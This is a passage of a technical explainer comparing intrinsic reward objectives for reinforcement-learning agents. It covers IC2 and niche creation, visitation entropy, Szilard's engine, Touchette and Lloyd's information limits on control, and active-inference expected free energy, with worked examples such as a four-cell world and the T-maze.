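The E in the information gain formula is an average over the previous latent state, weighted by the agent's belief at that time. The expected reward equals the information gain defined earlier if the agent knew the previous state exactly, but can be larger if it didn't. Suppose a particle stays in its cell with probability 0.99 and otherwise moves to the only other cell. An agent that can't see the particle gives each cell a probability of 1/2 at every step. It learns nothing, but the formula yields 2.3 bits per step because it compares the agent's even belief with a confident forecast from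 each possible previous state. In the neural network that Rhinehart and colleagues use, the updated belief depends on the same sampled previous state as the forecast, which should make the discrepancy smaller in practice.

By the calculation above, the niche creation reward is the sum of the certainty reward, −H(qₜ), and the IC2 reward, −KL(qₜ‖q̄).

Suppose that late in a long episode, the running average assigns a probability of 0.9 to the goat being in the field and 0.1 to the woods. The table shows the reward the agent would receive for each of four possible current beliefs.

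| Current belief | Certainty | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly in the field | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Certainly in the woods | 0 | −3.32 | −3.32 |
| 90% field, 10% woods | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 50% field, 50% woods | −1.00 | −1.74 | −0.74 |

The certainty reward doesn't distinguish between the field and the woods. Niche creation is highest if the agent is sure that the goat is in its usual place. The IC2 reward is highest if the agent is exactly as unsure as it has been on average, so the agent loses 0.15 bits by finding out that the goat is in the field.

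### Constancy without sharpness

The stated goal of Rhinehart and colleagues is low visitation entropy. If every belief in an episode is compared with the episode's final average, the mean niche creation reward is exactly minus the visitation entropy, so this reward matches the goal. The mean IC2 reward is different:

mean IC2 reward = mean belief entropy − visitation entropy

The two terms on the right differ by the mean divergence, so the IC2 reward penalizes beliefs for changing but not for being vague. Rhinehart and colleagues don't state this, but it follows directly from their formula. An agent whose belief never changes scores equally well whether that belief is vague or sharp. The same is true if the reward uses the running average instead of the final one, because an unchanging belief equals the running average at every step and the agent earns zero, the highest possible reward.

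The four-cell world shows how the five rewards differ. The table gives the limit of each action's average reward per step, in bits, as the episode gets longer.

| Action at every step | Certainty | Information gain | Niche creation | IC2 | Niche creation plus information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Watch | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only niche creation rewards stopping the particle more than any other behaviour. Information gain is highest for watching. The certainty reward is the same for watching and stopping, as is the sum of niche creation and information gain. The IC2 reward is the same for stopping and hiding, although an agent that hides never learns anything about the particle.

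In a short episode, hiding even scores better than stopping the particle, because hiding incurs no penalty. An agent that stops the particle at its first step still has one vague belief from before it acted. Its later, sharp beliefs differ from an average that includes this one, which adds up to a penalty of about 2.5 bits over ten steps.

Rhinehart and colleagues include the belief entropy so that the agent will widen its belief "to encourage exploration, and thus potentially find a broader niche". An agent that seeks only sharp, familiar beliefs may settle in the first quiet place it finds. To find a better one, it has to be uncertain for a while, and niche creation penalizes that uncertainty. In the goat example, the penalty for a 50/50 belief is 1.74 bits under niche creation but only 0.74 under IC2.

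*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) makes a more general version of this argument. Because minimizing surprise can lead to trivial solutions, it proposes that an agent should instead match its experience to a target distribution. If the target is a rich model of the world, the agent visits inputs in proportion to how well it can understand them. The target in IC2 is much poorer. It consists of the agent's own past beliefs in the same episode, so an agent that has had a dull episode so far has no incentive to leave its situation.

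Belief entropy is also a doubtful measure of exploration, because exploring often raises it for a while, but so does refusing to look. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *How to Explore with Belief*, ran into this problem while rewarding entropy rather than penalizing it. They want an agent to visit as many different states as possible, like a robot that has to search rough ground for an injured person. Since the agent can't see its true state, they score it by the entropy of states drawn from its beliefs over the episode. The agent can then raise its score through what they call hallucination, staying unsure of where it is so that its beliefs cover many states it may not have visited.

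Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for belief entropy. They tested it on small grids, including one with four rooms where the agent sees only which room it is in. With the penalty, the agent always learned faster or reached a better final result than without it.

With a suitably sized penalty, the remaining score is roughly the mean divergence of the beliefs from their average. Zamboni and colleagues maximize this quantity, while an IC2 agent minimizes it. Subtracting belief entropy makes sense for them because it stops an agent from raising its score by holding vague beliefs. If an agent is supposed to keep the world still, however, the same subtraction means that vague beliefs no longer worsen its score.

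The trained agents did better than this analysis suggests. Rhinehart and colleagues report that in TwoRoom the IC2 agent stopped 95% of the particles, while the niche creation agent stopped only 50%. One possible explanation is that a permanently vague belief is hard to keep. An agent's belief about a particle sharpens when the agent sees it and spreads out again when the particle leaves its view. The IC2 reward penalizes that spreading because it is a change in belief. An agent that never looks avoids the penalty, but once it has seen a particle, it can do so only by keeping the particle in sight or in place.

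### How the agent learns

The IC2 agent learns a model of the world from camera images, using three neural networks. The first forecasts the next latent state from the previous one and the agent's action. The second combines this forecast with the new image to update the belief, and the third reconstructs the image from the latent state. Training favours accurate reconstructions and forecasts that agree with the updated beliefs. Disagreement is measured with the same divergence that appears in the information gain reward, so training reduces information gain, while an agent with that reward looks for places where it is still large.

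The latent state consists of 16 variables with 16 possible values each, which makes 2⁶⁴ combinations. Within a single belief the variables are independent, so its entropy is the sum of 16 separate entropies, with a maximum of 64 bits. Averaging several beliefs removes this independence, so computing the entropy of the average would mean summing over all 2⁶⁴ combinations, which isn't feasible. The IC2 reward avoids this sum because the algorithm can draw a few latent states from the current belief and look up how probable each one is under that belief and under every recorded belief.

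Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent collects 20 episodes with its control policy and 20 with a separate exploration policy, which looks for data that the model predicts badly.
2. The model trains on all the data collected so far, from both policies.
3. The exploration policy trains on its own episodes and its own reward.
4. For every episode of the control policy, the algorithm records the belief at each step, updates the running average and calculates the IC2 reward. The control policy then trains on these rewards.

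Rhinehart and colleagues train both policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each of the other four rewards can replace the IC2 reward in the same procedure.

The control policy is a small network that takes the current belief as input. Training it does not change the model, so the policy can influence the model only through the data it collects. Rhinehart and colleagues chose this for simplicity, but it also prevents an easy way to cheat. If the reward could change the model, the agent could get steady beliefs from a model that represents nothing that moves.

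A weakness of the design is that the policy doesn't receive the running average, although its reward depends on it. The belief that the goat is in the woods produces a high reward after an episode spent in the woods and a low one after an episode in the field. A policy that receives only the current belief can distinguish these cases only to the extent that the network's memory of earlier observations affects that belief.

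### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

Rhinehart and colleagues take their motivation partly from physics. In a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell, a container of gas has two compartments with a small door between them. A "demon" watches the molecules and opens the door only at the right moments. In the version that Rhinehart and colleagues use, the demon lets molecules pass in one direction only, until all of them are on the same side. (Maxwell's own demon sorts them by speed.)

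Sorting the molecules lowers the entropy *S* of the gas. The energy available to do work is F = U − TS, where *U* is the total internal energy and *T* the temperature, so lower entropy means more available energy. The compressed gas could drive a piston, for example. The demon appears to gain this energy without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer is that the demon must store information about what it observes, and clearing its memory for the next observation releases enough heat to offset the gain.

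Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. His engine works in a cycle:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It observes which half the molecule is in, which gives it 1 bit of information.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, as it pushes the partition towards the empty half, lifts the weight.
4. The molecule takes up heat from the surroundings as it pushes, and at the end it can again be anywhere in the box.

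One cycle yields at most k_B T ln 2 of work, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without the observation, the demon would attach the weight on the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average.

The demon looks before it acts, much as the agent finds the goat before it builds the fence. Rhinehart and colleagues also expect an agent with low visitation entropy to accumulate "the equivalent of potential energy", which gives it control over its environment. They do not define this equivalent, and they acknowledge that they treat the connection informally. They suggest that a formal version might show in which environments the desired behaviour would emerge.

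The comparison is also incomplete because Szilard's demon gives up its knowledge of where the molecule is in order to raise the weight. Once the weight has risen, the molecule could be anywhere in the box again. An agent that minimizes visitation entropy has no reason to make that exchange. It would keep the molecule in one half of the box for good, and any potential energy it had accumulated would go unused unless someone gave it another goal.

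### A limit on what information can do for control

A theorem from control theory comes closest to making the demon's trade precise. Open-loop control means acting on a system without observing it, as a hand brake does. In closed-loop control, the controller first observes the system and then chooses an action accordingly. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), prove a limit on how much better closed-loop control can be:

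ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here *X* is the state of the system before the action and *C* is the state of the controller, which determines the action. ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy under closed-loop control, ΔH_open is the largest fall possible under open-loop control, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. Each bit of information the controller has about the state can therefore add at most one bit to the largest fall in entropy possible under open-loop control.

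Their simplest example is a two-state system, such as a switch that is on or off with equal probability. The controller can leave the switch alone or flip it. Without looking, it can't reduce the switch's 1 bit of entropy, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. If it looks first, it gains 1 bit of information and can remove the 1 bit of entropy by flipping the switch only when it is on, so that the switch always ends up off. If the controller could also force the switch off regardless of its position, it would need no information.

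Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, contains a proof with three steps:

1. After the controller has made a particular observation, the system has some remaining distribution, and the controller applies an action to it. That is just open-loop control with a different starting distribution, so the entropy falls by at most ΔH_open.
2. Averaged over observations, the entropy before the action is H(X) − I(X; C). The entropy after the action, for someone who knows the observation, is therefore at least H(X) − I(X; C) − ΔH_open.
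3. Someone who doesn't know the observation is at least as uncertain. The system's final entropy is therefore no lower than this, and rearranging gives the bound.

The first step works only if ΔH_open is the largest fall from *any* starting distribution, which is how the later paper defines it. Suppose a particle is equally likely to be in any of four cells, and the controller has two levers. Lever A only moves a particle from cell 2 to cell 1. Lever B moves a particle from cell 3 or 4 to cell 1, from cell 1 to cell 3, and from cell 2 to cell 4. Without looking, the controller can lower the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5 with either lever. If it learns whether the particle is in the first two cells or the last two, it can pick the lever that is certain to bring the particle to cell 1. One bit of information then improves the result by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds, because lever A lowers the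 entropy by a full bit when the particle is equally likely to be in cell 1 or 2.

A controller can also reduce entropy by less than the bound allows. Suppose the machine with the alarm from the first section has a button that repairs it if it is faulty but breaks it if it is working. A controller that presses the button whenever the alarm sounds gains 0.21 bits of information each time it listens. But the machine ends up faulty whenever the alarm is wrong, which again has a probability of 0.1, so the controller has not reduced the entropy.

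Holding a system steady may require a continuous supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd demonstrate this with the logistic map, a simple equation with chaotic solutions, in which small differences in the starting point grow at every step. The controller makes small adjustments to the equation when the state comes near a target, but the motion remains chaotic under every adjustment it can make. At one of their settings, uncertainty grows by 0.59 bits per step, so the controller must gain at least that much information per step to keep uncertainty from rising. At best, it can then keep the state within an interval about 1.5 times as wide as the precision of its measurements. In simulations with about 10,000 trajectories, a controller with a simple rounding sensor came close to this limit, while one with a noisier, bell-shaped measurement error did clearly worse.

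By contrast, an agent in the four-cell world can stop the particle without knowing where it is, and then needs no further information. The bound applies to this action too, but it concerns a different entropy from the one the agent minimizes. To someone who hasn't looked, the stopped particle is equally likely to be in any of the four cells, so its entropy is still 2 bits. Touchette and Lloyd insist that low entropy for someone who knows the controller's state does not mean that the controller has stabilized the system. By their standard, the agent would have to bring the particle to a known cell, as the demon does with the gas. This standard corresponds to averaging beliefs across episodes, whereas IC2 averages them within a single episode.

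The bound also covers only one action at a time, while visitation entropy covers a whole episode. Adding up the information from every step extends the bound to many actions, but *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls this version very weak. This version guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. Others may exceed it, because what a controller learned at earlier steps can still help it later.

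Even where the bound applies, it describes what a controller can achieve but doesn't give it a reason to act. If an agent's goal is to lower the entropy of the state, and it can't do so without observing the state, the bound implies that it must gather information first. An agent with a suitable open-loop action doesn't need to observe. An agent whose only goal is a sharp belief can stop after observing, because observation alone lowers its belief entropy. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller might equally well aim to raise a system's entropy, for example to mix two fluids, so the designer has to supply the goal of reducing it.

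## Information gain combined with preferences

In active inference, the designer states the agent's goals as a probability distribution over observations, giving high probability to those the agent should seek and low probability to those it should avoid. Expected free energy, a score that Karl Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, combines these preferences with information gain.

The theory treats choosing an action as a kind of inference. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that an active inference agent starts from the assumption that it has reached its goals and infers which actions would most probably have led there. An ordinary planner instead searches for actions that will reach a goal. Supporters of the theory consider it an advantage that the score already includes curiosity, whereas other methods add a separate bonus for exploring.

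### Deriving the score

A plan π is a fixed sequence of future actions. For one future step, the agent can work out three distributions from its model:

- q(s | π), its forecast of the state, whose entropy is the predicted entropy;
- q(o | π), its forecast of the observation;
- q(s | o, π), the belief it would hold after observing *o*.

The preferences are a fourth distribution, p_C(o), which the designer provides. Millidge and colleagues define the expected free energy of one step as

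G(π) = E[ log q(s | π) − log p̃(o, s) ]

The average E covers all the states and observations that the agent expects under the plan. The "biased" model p̃(o, s) describes a world in which observations follow the agent's preferences and the agent updates its beliefs as usual:

p̃(o, s) = p_C(o) q(s | o, π)

Substituting this into the definition gives

G(π) = −E[ log q(s | o, π) − log q(s | π) ] − E[ log p_C(o) ]

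The first average compares the belief after the observation with the forecast before it. It is the information gain from the first section, so:

**expected free energy = −information gain − E[ log p_C(o) ]**

The agent looks for plans with a low score. It can lower the score by learning more (epistemic value) or by making preferred observations more likely (pragmatic value). An observation with a preference of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the score, and one with a preference of 1/8 adds 3 bits. Active inference papers use natural logarithms, but base 2 ranks plans the same way.

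The other standard form starts from a fact noted in the first section: information gain also equals the entropy of the next observation minus the part due to noise, which is E[ H(o | s) ]. Putting this into the formula and regrouping gives

**expected free energy = KL( q(o | π) ‖ p_C(o) ) + E[ H(o | s) ]**

The first term, called risk, measures how far the expected observations are from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state. The two forms are equal when the agent's beliefs are exact. Van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* that the second form is an approximation when the beliefs are approximate.

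Risk is zero when the probabilities of the expected observations match those in the preferences. If the preferences give a reward a probability of 1/2, an agent that is certain to get the reward therefore still has a risk of 1 bit. A designer who wants the agent to get the reward every time has to give the reward nearly all the probability in the preferences.

### Ambiguity is not belief entropy

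Ambiguity is the uncertainty of the observation given the state, while belief entropy is the uncertainty of the state given the observation. Either can be high when the other is zero. In the four-cell world, an agent that hides always sees the same blank wall. The ambiguity is zero because the agent can predict what it will see, but its belief entropy is 2 bits. If the agent instead watches, and each cell flickers at random between two colours found in no other cell, the colour always reveals where the particle is. The belief entropy is then zero, but the ambiguity is 1 bit.

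The definitions of the first section connect the two quantities:

expected belief entropy = predicted entropy + ambiguity − observation entropy

Here, observation entropy means the entropy of the next observation. Reducing ambiguity therefore sharpens the belief only if the observations stay varied enough to tell the states apart.

### Why the agent visits the cue first

The usual example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the junction. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, and the reward is equally likely to be in either arm. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the reward. Once the agent enters an arm, it has to stay there.

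In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) describe a version in which the agent makes two moves. The correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time and a loss otherwise, and the wrong arm does the reverse. The cue is always right. The agent's preferences, expressed as probabilities, are 1/2 for a reward, 1/3 for no reward and 1/6 for a loss, which correspond to surprisals of 1, 1.58 and 2.58 bits.

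Working out the score of a single move from these numbers gives:

| Next location | Cost of expected outcomes | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Cue | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Either arm | 1.79 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.93 bits |

(The full scores are 3 bits higher everywhere, because the agent has equal preferences over four locations and two cue readings.)

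Based on preferences alone, the agent would be indifferent between the junction and the cue, and would avoid the arms. The 1 bit of information makes the cue the best choice. The risk and ambiguity form gives the same answer for a different reason. The junction has the same risk as the cue but 1 bit more ambiguity, because the agent gets a cue reading everywhere, and away from the cue's location the two possible readings are equally likely.

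After visiting the cue, the agent knows where the reward is and has nothing more to learn. The score is now 1.03 bits for the correct arm, 1.58 for staying out of the arms, and 2.55 for the wrong arm. The agent goes to the correct arm, which has the lowest score.

To score both moves in advance, many implementations add up the scores of the separate steps. Oddly, this makes going to the cue and staying there the best plan, at 1.17 bits, compared with 1.52 bits for going to the cue and then to an arm (lower is better). The sum counts the same bit of information twice. A fixed plan also has to specify an arm before the agent has seen the cue, so it is wrong half the time. This does no harm in the T-maze, because the agent plans again after every move.

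In the version that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, the agent samples a plan with probability proportional to e⁻ᴳ, where G is in natural units, so it does not always follow the best plan. With these mild preferences, it would go to the cue first in only 32% of cases, go to each arm in 26%, and stay at the junction in 16%. Other implementations avoid this by always choosing the best action or by using stronger preferences.

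In *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, Kouw (2026) gives the reward a preference of 99.8% and has the agent take the most probable action. In 200 trials, the agent minimizing expected free energy always visited the cue and reached the rewarding arm in two steps. A planner called Q-MDP, which assumes its uncertainty will vanish without having to gather information, reached it in 82% of trials.

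Q-MDP is a weak baseline because it assigns no value to gathering information. A better planner accounts for being able to choose the arm after reading the cue. With the preferences of van Oostrum and colleagues and no reward for information, the outcomes of reading the cue and then following it carry a penalty of 2.62 bits over two moves, compared with 3.17 for staying out of the arms and 3.58 for going straight to an arm. This planner therefore visits the cue just to get the reward. In the T-maze, the information term compensates for a planner's failure to account for how it can use the information later.

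It can't always make up for this. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) show why in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, using a maze in which the agent needs to adapt its moves to where it ends up. Five cells form a ring, and the goal is in one of two of them. A cue shows which one, but the agent leaves the cue from a random cell. The agent can set how reliable its movements are. If it lowers the reliability, it soon slides into a safe exit worth 0.33 points. At full reliability, finishing on the goal earns 1 point and finishing on any other cell of the ring loses 1.

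Suppose the agent visits the cue and then follows a fixed list of moves. It starts the list from a random cell, so it reaches the goal with probability 1/5 and expects to lose 0.6 points. An agent that compares fixed lists should therefore prefer the safe exit. An agent that plans a move for each cell can expect the full point. Nuijten and de Vries report that agents without an information term did not seek out the cue, and agents with fixed plans could not use it reliably. Agents with both an information term and adaptable plans solved the maze.

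### A reward for states that are hard to forecast

In the T-maze the reward stays in the same arm, so the agent can become more certain only by looking. When the agent can also make the state easier or harder to predict, seeking information can conflict with seeking a sharp belief, as it did for the die in the first section. Epistemic value is predicted entropy minus expected belief entropy, so it rewards the agent for entering situations where it can't predict the state but can then find out what it is.

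Suppose the agent in the four-cell world has already seen the particle and has equal preferences for the five things it might see: the blank wall and the particle in each of the four cells. Its preferences then add a penalty of 2.32 bits whatever it does.

| Action | Predicted entropy | Expected belief entropy | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 2.32 bits |
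| Watch | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 bits |

The agent watches the particle forever. If it stopped the particle, it would be just as certain about where the particle is but would gain no more information, so a stopped particle scores no better than a blank wall.

Any reason to stop the particle has to come from the preferences. Suppose the agent prefers to see the particle in cell 1, with probability *p*, and divides the rest equally among the other three cells. When the particle lands in cell 1, the agent can stop it there or go on watching. The costs per step are:

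- stop: −log₂ p
- watch: −¼ log₂ p − ¾ log₂[(1 − p)/3] − 2

The agent stops the particle only if *p* is above about 0.68. With a weaker preference, it lets the particle go because it values the information more than seeing the particle in its preferred position.

An agent that minimizes visitation entropy would stop the particle without any such preference, but in whichever cell it happened to be, while the active inference agent waits for cell 1. In the goat example, the designer of an active inference agent can decide whether the goat should end up in the field or in the woods. However, the designer has to know in advance which outcomes the agent should prefer and how strongly.

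Epistemic value also does not affect the agent's choices if every action yields the same amount of information, as in linear systems with Gaussian noise and fixed sensors.

### Preferences over states

So far the preferences have concerned observations. Many papers instead give the agent preferences p_C(s) over the hidden states themselves, which changes the score. Four ways of writing it are common:

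| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Epistemic and pragmatic value | −information gain − E[ log p_C(o) ] |
| Observation risk and ambiguity | KL( q(o \| π) ‖ p_C(o) ) + E[ H(o \| s) ] |
| State risk and ambiguity | KL( q(s \| π) ‖ p_C(s) ) + E[ H(o \| s) ] |
| Expected energy minus entropy | −E[ log p(o \| s) p_C(s) ] − H( q(s \| π) ) |

The first two are equal, as shown above, and so are the last two, but the two pairs are not equal to each other. Kenny (2026) shows in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that the score with state risk is never lower than the score with epistemic value, provided both sets of preferences come from the same model.

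Champion and colleagues have worked on reconciling the formulations by relating several of them to a single root definition under different assumptions about the preferences, according to Cooper and Velasquez (2026) in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*.

Such assumptions are necessary because preferences over states and observations can contradict each other. In Kouw's T-maze, for example, the agent prefers to see a reward 99.8% of the time, but even the better arm gives one only 98% of the time, so no preference over states could imply this preference over observations.

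The choice also affects behaviour. Suppose the agent in the four-cell world has equal preferences over the particle's four positions and has just seen the particle. Under the form with state risk, hiding and watching both score 0 and stopping scores 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to watch rather than hide. The agent does well on state risk when it can't predict the particle's position, whether or not it then finds out. With equal preferences over observations, watching was better than hiding by 2 bits.

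### Does free energy lead to curiosity?

Active inference aims to derive its objective rather than choose it. The starting point is variational free energy, a quantity that statisticians minimize when they can't calculate a belief exactly. For an observation *o* that the agent has already made, and an approximate belief q(s), it is

F = E[ log q(s) − log p(o, s) ]

F is never lower than the surprise −log p(o), which is high for observations to which the model assigns low probability. Minimizing F brings q(s) as close as possible to the exact belief. Friston's free energy principle holds that living things can be described as acting to keep F low. The usual argument for expected free energy is that if an agent always minimizes free energy, it should expect to choose plans that will minimize it in the future.

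Millidge and colleagues object that this argument doesn't lead to expected free energy. The most natural way to extend F, they argue, is to keep its formula, add the plan and average over the observations that the agent expects. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[ log q(s | o, π) − log p̃(o, s) ]

It differs from expected free energy only in its first distribution, which is the belief after the observation instead of the forecast before it. But subtracting one formula from the other gives:

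**expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain**

The information term is therefore an addition. Millidge and colleagues also split the free energy of the future into a term for how well the observations fit the states and a term for information gain. Information gain has the opposite sign here, so it is penalized. They conclude that an agent minimizing this quantity would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

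That conclusion is a little too strong for the preferences used in the derivation above. If p̃(o, s) = p_C(o) q(s | o, π), the belief after the observation cancels out and the free energy of the future is just −E[ log p_C(o) ]. The agent then ignores information rather than avoiding it. In the T-maze, the junction and the cue would both score 1.58 bits. Kouw finds the same cancellation in a related form of free energy. Either way, minimizing the free energy of the future gives the agent no reason to go to the cue, which is enough to refute the usual argument.

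Millidge and colleagues also compare the free energy of the future and expected free energy as bounds on expected surprise under the agent's preferences. The free energy of the future is never lower than this surprise, so reducing it limits the surprise. Expected free energy is usually lower than the surprise, and the gap grows as the agent learns more. A low expected free energy may therefore mean that the agent expects to learn a lot rather than to get what it prefers.

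The free energy of the expected future, proposed as an alternative to expected free energy, is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it would like to happen. It keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made the observation, so the agent could use a single objective for both perceiving and planning. But it equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, so it rewards the agent for unpredictable observations even if they are uninformative about hidden states. If an agent has equal preferences over everything it might see, expected free energy gives it no reason to watch a television tuned to static, but under the free energy of the expected future, static would be among the best things to watch.

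Kenny reaches a similar verdict by looking at how papers justify the standard form. The derivation relies on two approximations:

1. q(s | o) ≈ q(s): an observation leaves the belief about the state unchanged.
2. p(s, o) ≈ q(s | o) p(o): the model's joint distribution combines the agent's updated belief with its preferences over observations.

Together they make the state and the observation independent, so the mutual information between them is zero. The final formula therefore rewards the agent for gaining information from observations, even though its derivation assumes that they carry none.

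Without these approximations, Kenny finds that the expected value of variational free energy is state risk plus the entropy of the next observation. That entropy is the sum of ambiguity and information gain, so information gain again increases the quantity the agent minimizes. In the four-cell world with equal preferences over positions, hiding scores 0, while watching the particle or stopping it scores 2 bits. The agent therefore stares at the wall, a version of the dark-room problem discussed in the next section.

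Kenny suggests minimizing state risk alone. State risk is a divergence between two distributions, so standard algorithms can reduce it with every update, which they can't guarantee for expected free energy. Reducing state risk tends to increase information gain, but Kenny notes that it isn't guaranteed to. In the four-cell world it doesn't, because hiding and watching have the same state risk.

### Adding the information term back

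Several researchers have since derived expected free energy, or something close to it, from variational inference, partly for practical reasons. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so scoring them one by one soon becomes impossible. Message passing, in which the parts of a model exchange local results until the results are consistent, can minimize variational free energy. Expected free energy doesn't have the right mathematical form for this, because it averages over observations the agent hasn't made.

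An agent that minimizes a version of variational free energy suited to message passing doesn't normally seek information. Van de Laar and colleagues add the constraint that each predicted observation must take one definite value, which builds in the assumption that the agent will observe something. In a simulated T-maze, the constrained agent planned several steps ahead to visit the cue. It also collected the expected reward in more variants of the maze than an agent that used expected free energy.

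In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) change the model instead of constraining the beliefs. They multiply it by the agent's preferences over states and by extra factors that they call epistemic priors. Leaving aside what the agent might learn about the model's parameters, there are two of these:

- p̃(π) ∝ exp( H[ q(s | π) ] ), which favours plans whose resulting states are hard to forecast;
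- p̃(s) ∝ exp( −H[ q(o | s) ] ), which favours states that produce predictable observations.

Free energy includes the negative logarithm of each factor in the model. The preferences therefore contribute −E[ log p_C(s) ] and the first prior contributes −H[ q(s | π) ], and these two terms sum to the state risk. The second prior contributes the ambiguity. The total is the state form of the expected free energy, plus a complexity penalty for beliefs that depart from the original model. A third prior adds a reward for model information gain.

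In the four-cell world, the first prior makes hiding or watching four times as probable as stopping a particle the agent has seen, because it turns 2 bits of predicted entropy into a factor of 2². The standard score implicitly favors states that are hard to forecast, and the prior turns this preference into an explicit assumption about what the agent will do.

The construction is circular because the priors depend on the beliefs they help to determine. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) therefore start from uninformative beliefs, then alternate between calculating the priors and updating the beliefs. They warn that this procedure may not converge, but it let them plan 22 steps ahead in a small grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door. They could not have scored every plan in this world, which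 has about 5⁴⁹ possible observations.

These results show that variational inference can minimize expected free energy, but not that the free energy principle requires an agent to be curious, a claim Millidge and colleagues dispute. Nuijten and colleagues choose the priors to produce the terms they need. Changing the sign in the exponent of the first prior would give an agent that prefers predictable states but still plans by variational inference.

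Kouw's method comes closer to a justification, because it says how much information the agent should want. The expected information gain has to be at least as large as the entropy of the agent's preferences. The agent then prefers plans with a high value of

E[ log p_C(o) ] + γ × information gain

where the algorithm calculates the weight γ from the constraint. If the agent would gather enough information anyway, γ is 0 and the agent isn't curious at all. If no plan can provide enough, γ rises to a cap of 1,000. Setting γ to 1 gives exactly the expected free energy, in the form with preferences over observations. Kouw confirmed this in the T-maze, where the two methods gave plans the same probabilities up to rounding error.

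But the constraint doesn't single out γ = 1. It also makes an agent more curious when its preferences are vaguer, since vague preferences have a higher entropy. The preferences that van Oostrum and colleagues use have an entropy of at least 1.46 bits, but their maze contains only 1 bit of information about the reward, so the constraint would be impossible to meet and γ would rise to its cap. The agent would then seek little except information.

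### Expected free energy as a belief-dependent reward

Cooper and Velasquez set aside the question of where the objective comes from and treat it as a belief-dependent reward. They first consider problems where the agent can make observations at a cost and then has to commit to a decision, such as a diagnosis. For an observation with cost *c* and information gain *I*, they use the score

G(observe) = c − I + E[ lowest G available afterwards ]

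The score for committing to a decision is the negative of its expected reward. The score includes the effect of future choices, since the agent's next choice can depend on what it observes. Reversing the signs in the formula gives the standard equation for a planner that earns ordinary rewards plus its information gain, so without discounting, the agent and this planner choose the same actions.

Cooper and Velasquez extend the proof to problems in which the agent also moves around, such as inspecting a structure for faults. In all of these problems, gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged, so information gain equals the expected fall in belief entropy that Benchetrit and colleagues reward. The proof therefore covers only cases where active inference and the older sensing objective agree, which excludes cases like the four-cell world.

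Designers usually adjust the weight on information for each task, but Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference fixes it at 1, because both parts of the score are in the same units when information is measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). In their experiments, a weight of 1 did at least as well as planning for reward alone over the same number of steps. The advantage grew with the number of states, and in an eight-by-eight grid world it succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for planning for reward alone. But when they tried a range of weights on five problems, a weight of 1 earned the most reward in only two, and a weight of 0.5 did best in the other three.

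The theory can't determine the weight by itself, because Cooper and Velasquez take the rewards directly from the task, and these can be in any unit. Suppose an agent earns a dollar for a correct guess between two equally likely states and loses a dollar for a wrong one. A test that is right 80% of the time costs 70 cents. The test raises the expected reward from 0 to 60 cents, so buying it loses 10 cents on average. It also provides 0.19 nats of information. If the agent counts in dollars, it buys the test, because the information adds 0.19 and the loss is only 0.10. If it counts in cents, it doesn't, because the loss is 10 and the information still adds only 0.19.

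## Predictable observations as a sufficient goal

The objectives discussed so far all require the agent to hold a belief about the hidden state, and expected free energy also requires preferences. An agent that is only meant to make its observations predictable needs neither. It needs only a record of its past observations, so that it can tell common ones from rare ones.

Working without a belief also protects the agent from overlooking things that a model might leave out. An agent that minimizes belief entropy ignores a goat that its model doesn't represent, but a goat that wanders in and out of view makes the camera images harder to predict even if the agent has no concept of a goat.

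*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) argues that an agent seeking predictable observations can succeed by doing nothing only in a world that stays still by itself. The paper calls a world unstable if disruptive events keep happening even when the agent does nothing. For example, a robot outdoors faces changing weather and has to build a shelter to keep its conditions steady. In Tetris, pieces keep falling, so an idle player soon has a full board.

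Most intrinsic objectives reward novelty instead. Berseth and colleagues argue that this suits typical video games, where little happens until the player does something skilful. In an unstable world, new things happen even if the agent only watches, but it has to learn how to make its observations predictable.

### How SMiRL works

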